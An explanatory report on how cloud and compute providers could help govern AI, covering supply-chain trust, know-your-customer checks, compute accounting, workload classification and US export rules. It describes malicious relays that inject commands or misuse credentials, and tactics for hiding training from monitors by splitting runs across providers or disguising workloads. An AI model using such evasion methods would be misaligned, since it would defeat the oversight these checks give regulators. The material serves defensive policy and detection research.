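# Compute and Infrastructure Providers in AI Governance: Checking the AI Supply Chain for Trust and Security

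## Which companies handle an AI request, and what is each trusted with?

The AI supply chain is the set of companies whose data, models, software and machines contribute to an AI system's answer. Many proposals for governing AI focus on infrastructure providers (also called "compute providers" or "cloud providers"), the companies in this chain that own or rent out the data centres and chips on which AI runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies could protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what their customers do and sometimes cut a customer off. How far that could work depends on which companies handle a request, what each can read on the way, and how one company could show another that it kept its promises.

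An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts over many rounds until the model does well on example data. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Inference means running a trained model. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), the machine combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and an answer comes out. Computation in both training and inference is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites an estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 passed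 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred million billion billion.

The model owner is the organisation that trained or adapted a model and holds the rights to its weights. Some owners publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, also requiring a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to a copy that somebody else hosts.

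### One request from a clinic

For example, doctors at a clinic in the United States might use a note-taking application, often called an AI scribe, that listens to the consultation and drafts a structured note for the patient's file. The company that sells the application is the service provider, and it has no model of its own. It sends the transcript and parts of the patient's record to a relay, which is a reseller or router that passes requests on to other companies' models. The relay picks an inference provider, a company that runs a trained model and returns its answers. This inference provider has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on chips it rents in an infrastructure provider's data centre. The draft note comes back by the same route.

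The clinic is invented, but chains like this exist. LiveKit, which sells tools for voice applications, publishes separate lists of its data centre and inference suppliers. The table describes the clinic's case, assuming nobody has added special protection.

| Company | Can it read the record? | Does it hold the weights? | What does it log? | What can it not see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | Yes | No | Whatever its contract with the clinic allows | Whether the answer came from the model it ordered |
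| Relay | Yes, while the request passes through | No | Token counts and timings at least, sometimes text | What the inference provider does with the record |
| Inference provider | Yes | Yes, a downloaded copy | Anything from nothing to the full text | Which clinic is asking, unless the text gives it away |
| Infrastructure provider | Not in normal business, though control of the machines could let it | The same | Billing and hardware use | What a given computation is about |
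| Model owner | No | Yes, like everyone who downloaded them | Nothing | That the request took place |

The service provider handles the most varied material. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* lists audio, transcripts and structured health records among the data that scribes process, and concludes that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, will cover them. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a company that receives or stores patient records on a clinic's behalf is a "business associate", and so is each cloud subcontractor below it. Each needs a contract with the organization above it, although the clinic may well have signed only the first of these contracts. A cloud company is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key to them. Services that only transmit records, like the post, are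 exempt, but cloud companies generally don't qualify for this exception.

Ordinary internet encryption protects a message only between neighbours in the chain, so it does not stop a relay from reading what it forwards. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay handles each request. The relay ends the sender's encrypted session and checks the sender's credential. It then chooses one of the accounts it holds with inference providers, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request over a second encrypted session. When the answer arrives, the relay passes it back and records the token count for billing. Between the two sessions, the whole record and the whole answer are readable inside the relay. Because the relay swaps credentials, the inference provider deals with the relay's account and has no direct sign of the clinic behind it. The service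 provider cannot tell from outside whether the text it gets back is the inference provider's answer or a substitute.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 relays, in which 9 inserted malicious commands into the answers and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. These shares, roughly 2 and 4 per cent, are better read as a minimum. As Xie and colleagues point out, a dishonest relay can wait for a chosen keyword or a certain number of requests before it acts, so an examiner with a limited set of test questions would see nothing wrong. People still use relays, partly because official access can be expensive or unavailable in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that claim to pass on the output of official models, and surveyed 187 academic papers to find out how common their use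 was in research.

A relay can keep logs after a request is complete, even when it is open about its practice. OpenRouter, a large relay, stores token counts and response times for every request. Prompt logging is off unless the customer turns it on, but OpenRouter takes a small sample of prompts for anonymous categorisation and screens all traffic for child sexual abuse material. According to its support pages, customers cannot have their activity logs deleted. OpenRouter relies mainly on what companies further down the chain declare about their own practices. When it cannot establish an inference provider's policy, it takes the prudent default of assuming that the provider both keeps the data and trains on them.

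The inference provider has to read the record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights, so all three are unencrypted somewhere in the machine during inference. The provider's policy determines what it keeps afterwards. OpenRouter sorts the providers it routes requests to into those that don't routinely store anything, those that may keep prompts and answers only to prevent abuse, and those that hold data for a stated period and in some cases train on it.

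If the clinic's application had used a closed model, the model's owner would often have run the inference as well and received the record. Owners differ in what they keep. Google logs paying customers' prompts and answers for a limited time to detect misuse, and does not use them to improve its products. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was keeping business customers' data for 30 days for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a design that would send it a narrow safety signal without giving it access to the text. The owner of an open-weight model never receives the record, so it cannot notice if somebody misuses the model.

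Infrastructure providers, at the bottom of the chain, could look at more than they normally do. Heim and colleagues note that these providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, but would need access to a customer's own code and data to learn details such as which data went into a training run. The provider controls the machines, however, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the administration interfaces through which a cloud company's staff can typically shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's service. A contract ordinarily restricts what the provider may do. In its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, agrees not to access, use or share the data Meta puts on its systems except as the service or the law requires. It reserves the right to access information for court orders, security threats,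 fraud and support requests.

The set of infrastructure providers also changes. The inference provider Baseten lists Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as suppliers of computing power on its public security page, the *Trust Center*. It announced two more suppliers, Datasection on October 20, 2026, and Buzz HPC on November 6. A clinic two or three links up the supply chain would have to follow these notices closely to know whose data centers its records might pass through.

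### Roles and companies

A company can have several of these roles, though each company in the clinic's chain has only one. Google owns models, runs inference on them and owns the data centres. Amazon and Microsoft rent out bare machines and also sell inference as a finished service. Meta trains models, puts them into its own products and runs its own data centres, but it is also a customer of CoreWeave, under a contract that covers both infrastructure and software platforms for using it. Heim and colleagues want rules for infrastructure providers to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, because a large firm could otherwise avoid the rules by declaring its use internal.

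The clinic could instead download an open-weight model and run it on a computer in its own building, so that fewer companies handle the record. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as a benefit of open weights when sensitive data must stay on particular premises. But when one firm owns the model, the service and the machines, its claims are harder to check because no other firm has records that could contradict them.

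Researchers divide the supply chain in other ways, depending on what they want to find. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, divide it into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who creates or develops, hosts and uses each one. They want to help buyers such as hospitals work out whom to question. They contrast this with a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which uses hardware, cloud, data, models and applications because its subject is market power. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, want to know who can put right a harm, so they list intermediaries, public-facing companies and users separately.

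Papers define these roles differently, which matters when a company's duties depend on its role. Hopkins and colleagues count chip makers as infrastructure providers. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only ready-made models from their definition, so the clinic's inference provider would have none of the duties they propose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "service provider" for the cloud company, but here it means the seller of the application.

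### What "trust and security" covers

The phrase runs together three demands that can fail separately.

The most familiar requirement is secrecy. Outsiders, and companies in the chain that don't need access, should not be able to read the record or copy the weights. A published model's weights are already public, but if the service provider adapts that model on its own collection of clinical notes, it owns a new model whose weights are worth stealing.

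Customers also trust providers to run the service they promised. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital chatbot that normally consults a specialised medical model but silently falls back on a general one when the medical model is unavailable. No records leak, but the doctors don't get the service the hospital bought. Encryption doesn't prevent this. HHS makes a related point that encrypting stored records hides them from unauthorised readers but doesn't prevent them from being corrupted or lost.

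The last requirement is that companies use data only as agreed. An inference provider may run the right model and keep outsiders away, but still store the data for a year or train on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a separate requirement called containment, under which the system should process data only for inference and not save, copy or log it in a way that allows later access.

Buyers often go ahead without good reason to believe any of the three. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 71 people who supply, deploy or buy language models. It found that in some links of the chain, buyers rely on suppliers without trusting them, because they know too little about the chain or have too little power to do anything else.

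### Five kinds of evidence

A company that wants to offer better grounds has five kinds of evidence available, here from weakest to strongest.

1. A promise or contract: the company undertakes to behave in a certain way, as in the "clear promise" of OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep eligible customers' prompts or answers.
2. An audit or certificate: an outside examiner inspects the company and reports, as a third party did for Amazon's claim that its staff cannot reach into customers' machines on one of its systems. (A company's own list of its security controls is still a promise.)
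3. Statistical testing from outside: a buyer compares many answers with those of the genuine model, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, did with 20 relays, flagging 7 of the 10 cheap ones and 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more.
4. Attestation: the hardware signs a statement of which program it is running, and the buyer checks this before sending any data.
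5. Mathematical proof: cryptography guarantees the result whatever the machine's owner does, for instance by computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, a method that Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 to be still too immature for AI inference at the required speed and scale.

The order reflects how much the buyer must trust without proof, and a stronger kind does not make the weaker ones redundant. Statistical tests can detect a swapped model, but not whether somebody kept a copy of the record. Attestation identifies a program but, as Xie and colleagues stress, does not show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read the code. Once the finished note is back with the service provider, which needs to read it, the clinic can rely only on the contract and whatever an auditor can find.

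## Why govern AI through the companies that supply computing power?

Many proposals put infrastructure providers at the centre of AI governance because the developers of the largest models cannot do without them. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and few companies own that many. Developers can keep their data, code and plans private, but they depend on outside suppliers for chips. However, a provider normally knows nothing about what its customers' computations are for.

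Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give four reasons in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them. Their number and speed are easy to measure. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, and ownership of the large data centres is also concentrated, though less so. The argument concerns "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and applies much less to small models, such as one that might draft a clinic's notes.

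### The example of the banks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, started from a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US providers did not have to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they expected Chinese customers to turn to other suppliers and US companies to lose business. They also thought that renting was easier to control than selling, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or stop its new owner from combining it with others.

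The proposed remedy comes from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers. An infrastructure provider would run a know-your-customer check on anyone whose use of computing passes a set threshold. The customer would supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning people who hold at least 25 per cent of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in broad terms what the computing was for, and find out about anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would report high-risk customers to the government. These might include a company on the Entity List (a US list of restricted foreign organisations), one with unclear sources of money, or one asking for far more computing than the leading models of the day had needed.

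Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. That training run cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer on this scale could easily afford the paperwork. Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall near the threshold.

Banks have a mixed record on reporting, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. US banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke up their transactions to stay below the limit, a practice known as structuring. Complying with financial-crime rules is also expensive, and cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller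 burden for computing because so few companies would be involved. That is plausible while the threshold stays near the computing power used to train the most advanced models, but a fixed threshold will cover more customers as training runs grow.

### Four roles for infrastructure providers

Heim and colleagues go further than identity checks and give infrastructure providers four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They compare this with aviation, where governments already require airlines to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

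Securing means protecting the model weights and data on the provider's machines. The provider guards the building, installs security updates on its hardware and isolates customers' machines from one another. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that such measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. They therefore want stricter security standards for providers that host frontier models.

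Compute providers can record who rented which chips and for how long, and most already do so for billing. If a model caused an injury or a large financial loss, investigators could use these records to trace who developed it and where it ran.

Verification requires the provider to check a developer's claims against those records. Suppose a developer has used enough computing power to cross a reporting threshold, but says it trained several small models rather than one large one. The provider compares this account with how the chips were used, and asks for an explanation if the two don't match. It might then refer the case to a regulator.

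As an enforcer, a provider withholds computing power. For example, it could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Providers can already suspend a customer's account whenever they need to, but they cannot stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider that discovers a violation may leave the penalty to the authorities, and it may also have to cut off a customer because of intelligence gathered by the police. The scheme works best when the provider is independent of the developer. If one company fills both roles, or the two have close financial ties, a false report benefits both the provider and the developer. For such cases, Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny, including whistleblower schemes and direct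 inspections. This exception is large because several leading developers run their own data centres or are partly owned by companies that do.

### What a provider can learn without reading customers' data

Heim and colleagues reviewed the information that providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it. The table summarises their assessment.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
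|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | How much computation, and roughly what kind | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | What kind of computation, and how much | Usually | In part, probably with a loss of speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | What kind of computation, and how much | Some providers do | In part, probably with a loss of speed |
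| Code, data and training settings | Which model ran and what data trained it | No | Depends on the method of checking |

Identity is the least technical of these and perhaps the easiest to fake. A well-funded customer can hide behind a shell company, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Checking every customer this way would be too expensive, but few rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

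Workload classification uses outside signs to tell whether a customer is training a model, running one (inference), or doing something else. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange results in regular patterns, with little external traffic. The load from inference tends to vary with user requests, and data constantly flow in and out over the internet. Providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

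Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could check what customers do with its hardware. The provider would list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model, and collect readings from known workloads on each. It would use these readings to set simple limits or train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Customers who rent such hardware would declare what they intend to do with it. The provider would compare each declaration with the classifier's result and follow up on doubtful cases.

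The provider cannot learn from any of this which model ran, what data trained it, or whether the developer carried out a safety test that it reported. To find out, it would need direct access to the customer's code or data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove particular facts about a computation while keeping the rest secret. Until then, a provider might discover that someone was running inference on its chips, but not whether the model was the one a clinic's software supplier had paid for.

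### Counting the computation

Compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer has used, needs less information than classification. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

Total FLOP = peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100 per cent in a large training run because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another.

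Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and works at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the customer uses

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about three times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and imposes extra duties on its developer. It is less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, the US threshold was originally higher than the compute used for any existing model, while the European one covered three or four models.

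The provider can act before the 90 days end. Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, this customer would trigger the first warning on day 15 and the second on day 24, and would cross the threshold on day 29. If it had not passed its know-your-customer check by then, the provider would cut off its access. In practice the provider would probably have begun the check much earlier, because customers talk to a sales team before renting 10,000 chips.

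Billing records show the number of chips and the hours, and the chip's peak speed is known, but the result is inexact because the provider may have to guess the utilisation. If it assumes 100 per cent to be safe, the estimate rises to 7.8 × 10^25. Readings from the chips would make the estimate more precise. Power consumption can help too, although it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

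A customer's total also includes more than the final training run. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment with a model and refine it, so total use can be two to four times what the final run required. In the example, the finished model might account for only 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which could be above or below the European threshold. The customer may not have trained a model at all, since a popular chatbot could use as much computation answering questions. Compute accounting therefore gives an upper limit on training compute, and the provider needs workload classification to tell how much of the total was training.

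The threshold is meant to pick out models that might be dangerous, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can. Its training took less than 10^23 FLOP, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A harmful specialised model trained with so little computation would fall below either threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to reach any given level of ability. Heim and his colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few developers with very large computing budgets, as long as extra computation keeps improving results. This is a good reason to monitor the frontier, but even on this argument, abilities once limited to frontier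 models will become available to people whom nobody is monitoring.

### Splitting the job among providers

Suppose the same customer instead rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers. Each provider would count about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25, and would see the customer pass the 50 per cent warning but stop just short of the 80 per cent one. Only somebody who added up all four records would find the total of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers the use of billing records ready for deployment today, but names as a principal limitation that one provider's records do not cover what a customer does elsewhere.

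A customer could also train part of the model with one provider after another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. If the customer in the example rented all 10,000 chips from each of the four providers in turn, for 22.5 days each, every total would again be too low to report. But each provider would see that the customer was computing fast enough to cross the threshold within a month, and could ask why it was leaving.

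Heim and colleagues also doubt that splitting would work for the models that matter most. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the one before. If the threshold lies just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the training of a next-generation model among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each. Few companies can supply computing on that scale, and coordinating the work among them would be slow and hard to conceal. The argument is convincing for a run ten times over the threshold, but much weaker for the run in the example, which is only three times over and needs just four providers.

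Providers would have to pool information to catch such a customer. Because they are competitors, Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges, and they ask the authorities for guidance or, if necessary, legislation. They take some encouragement from an earlier statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

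Pooling records helps only if providers can tell which records belong to the same customer. A buyer using four shell companies with different names would look like four modest customers, however carefully the providers compared their lists. An accurate total depends on the identity checks, especially on whether each provider has traced its customer to the real owner.

### Audits of the computing supplied

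Ansari points out that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures. Avellar and Grunewald's "compute provisioning audits" would supply a second set of figures from the compute providers.

Avellar and Grunewald consider a case in which the US government might let a foreign cloud company buy advanced US chips if it caps the computation it supplies to customers outside the United States. The company would use its billing records and its logs of which customer had which chips to apply the formula above to each customer. It would then check that the results added up to the total chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year it would send the results to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers US export controls. To limit the intrusion, the audits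 could cover only heavy users in high-risk countries. Avellar and Grunewald also want providers to share data on a platform like those that banks use to detect fraud, because customers could otherwise divide their work as described above.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent could get round it. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. The method relies heavily on the honesty of the cloud company, which compiles the logs and does the arithmetic. Avellar and Grunewald accept that companies could falsify documents, but argue that a check is still worth having if it makes cheating more expensive. The 90-day training run in the example could also begin and end between two reports, in which case the audit might lead to a penalty but would come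 too late to stop the training.

### How well can a provider recognise training?

Early results in classifying AI workloads were good but came from easy conditions. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten kinds of model. They add that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and that real customers would be more varied. A 5 per cent error rate might also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator. In April 2026 Ansari considered classification ready for use where customers cooperate, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

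Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since carried out such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Their 1,404 runs on nine types of chip covered training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. On ordinary workloads, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, detecting 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of the others.

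When training is rare, even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If a provider examined 1,000 jobs, of which 20 were training, a classifier with these error rates would find nearly all of the 20 but would also flag about 30 of the other 980. A provider can make the classifier more cautious, which means missing some training jobs, or it can treat an alarm as a reason to ask the customer a question.

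Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. They tested it on each of the resulting 20 families of disguise without having trained it on any examples from that family. It still detected at least 90 per cent of the training in 15 of the 20, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases. Disguise also weakens the defence against customers who split a training run among several providers. If a customer disguises each part as inference, the providers' pooled records will show a large customer, but not necessarily a large training run.

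The test assumes that nobody tampers with the readings. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who controls only its own software, but not for a provider that wants to hide its own training, since the provider controls the machines that report the readings. Several researchers have therefore tried measuring electricity from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and separated training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. After the researchers hardened the detector, it caught at least 99 per cent of disguised training for three of the four disguises they tried. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements of a chip's electrical supply, in this case to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator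 declared.

Inspectors are unlikely to get a probe onto every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what inspectors could learn from one power meter for a whole facility. Training draws more power while the chips calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle of about a second, which the method tries to detect in the meter's readings. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best of eight disguises hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised in this way. These figures come from simulated power data, and the method would also flag other work with a similar cycle.

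In small-scale experiments, Kimpson and colleagues also found that disguised training needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If this holds for large models, a cloud customer who hid a training run this way would need about two to almost four times as many chip-hours, all of which would appear on the bill.

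## What does the law now require of infrastructure providers?

The United States does not require cloud companies to identify all their customers or to report large training runs, although the Commerce Department proposed both duties in January 2024. But since November 19, 2026, US export rules have required a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, operators must find out who owns their customers. European law regulates how well providers protect their systems more than it regulates who rents them.

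### US rules before November 2026

In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed know-your-customer rules for US cloud companies. In Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS, describes what the proposal would have required. Providers would verify their customers' identities and make foreign resellers of their services do the same. They would also report to the government within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity, the amount of computation, the expected training dates and how the model's weights were protected. Commerce could order providers to restrict service to a customer, or a whole country, with a record of using US cloud services for cyberattacks.

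The reporting duty would have been hard to apply because its only technical threshold was a model with "at least tens of billions of parameters", and a provider cannot count the parameters of a customer's model from outside. Fist also asks whether a French developer would want a US cloud company, often a direct competitor, to track what kinds of models the developer was training.

The proposal has no legal force. The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The identity checks were based on President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of cloud services, and the reports on training were based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump has since revoked the Biden order, so the government could probably still finalize the identity checks but would need another legal basis for the reports.

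Executive Order 14110 had also required the owners of computing power to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 16-bit precision. The reporting requirement ended with the order.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in the last week of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on certain model weights. It also expanded a 2024 scheme, described in the Bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, under which the government approved trusted foreign data centres in advance. According to a summary on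 JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, approved companies from the most trusted countries could have built data centres in most of the world. Companies from most other countries could have applied for a narrower, national approval.

According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, current to August 2026, an operator seeking approval must provide either a credible plan to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards or a record of having met them. The operator must also have no ties to foreign military or military-intelligence users.

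The US government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until it issued a new rule in November 2026. Until then, Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure about the parts that restated older guidance. The rescission removed most of the Diffusion Rule, possibly including the latest version of the security conditions.

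A narrower customer check did take effect in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China. The conditions in the Federal Register require the company receiving the chips to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

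### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not legally buy. The Bureau had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies built businesses on such rentals. Megaspeed International, for example, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. By August, a US agency was mapping such rentals, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

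The official text of the new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an "interim final rule", which lets the government skip much of the usual procedure (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule already binds companies, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a Bureau statement quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule until the White House forced it to.

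A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country when four conditions hold together:

1. The chips, or the computers that contain them, are on the US control list for advanced computing.
2. They will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, to certain customers.
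3. Those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.
4. The company has "knowledge" of this use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a company cannot escape by deliberately avoiding the facts.

The Bureau will review applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

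The headquarters test also takes into account where a customer's parent company is based. If a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai rents chips in Norway, the Norwegian operator has to treat it as Chinese. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) must therefore perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. As the test is worded, a minority Chinese investor would not by itself make a European customer Chinese, but the operator still has to find out about the investor to judge who controls the company.

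The licence requirement can also apply after the chips arrive. If an operator buys them for European customers and later offers Chinese companies more than the threshold, the Bureau requires a licence from the data centre's owner or operator, or from whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building US chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with little US content does not apply.

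### How much computing power is 12,000,000 units?

US export rules define a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is often the same for both. TPP excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros ("sparsity"), which manufacturers often include in their advertised figures.

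Nvidia's H100, in the SXM version built for large servers, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore

989 × 16 = 15,824,

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The same calculation for an older and a newer Nvidia chip gives very different numbers.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
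|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (SXM) | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

This threshold is low compared with earlier ones. Under Executive Order 14110, owners had to report only clusters at least about 130 times larger. TPP measures the capacity available at any moment, whereas the FLOP totals in the EU's AI Act measure work done over time. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than a year to perform the 10^25 FLOP at which the European presumption begins. A limit on capacity is easier to administer, since an operator need only count the chips it makes available. It also covers Chinese companies that train no models and only run them to answer users' questions. The Bureau intends this, as the official text refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

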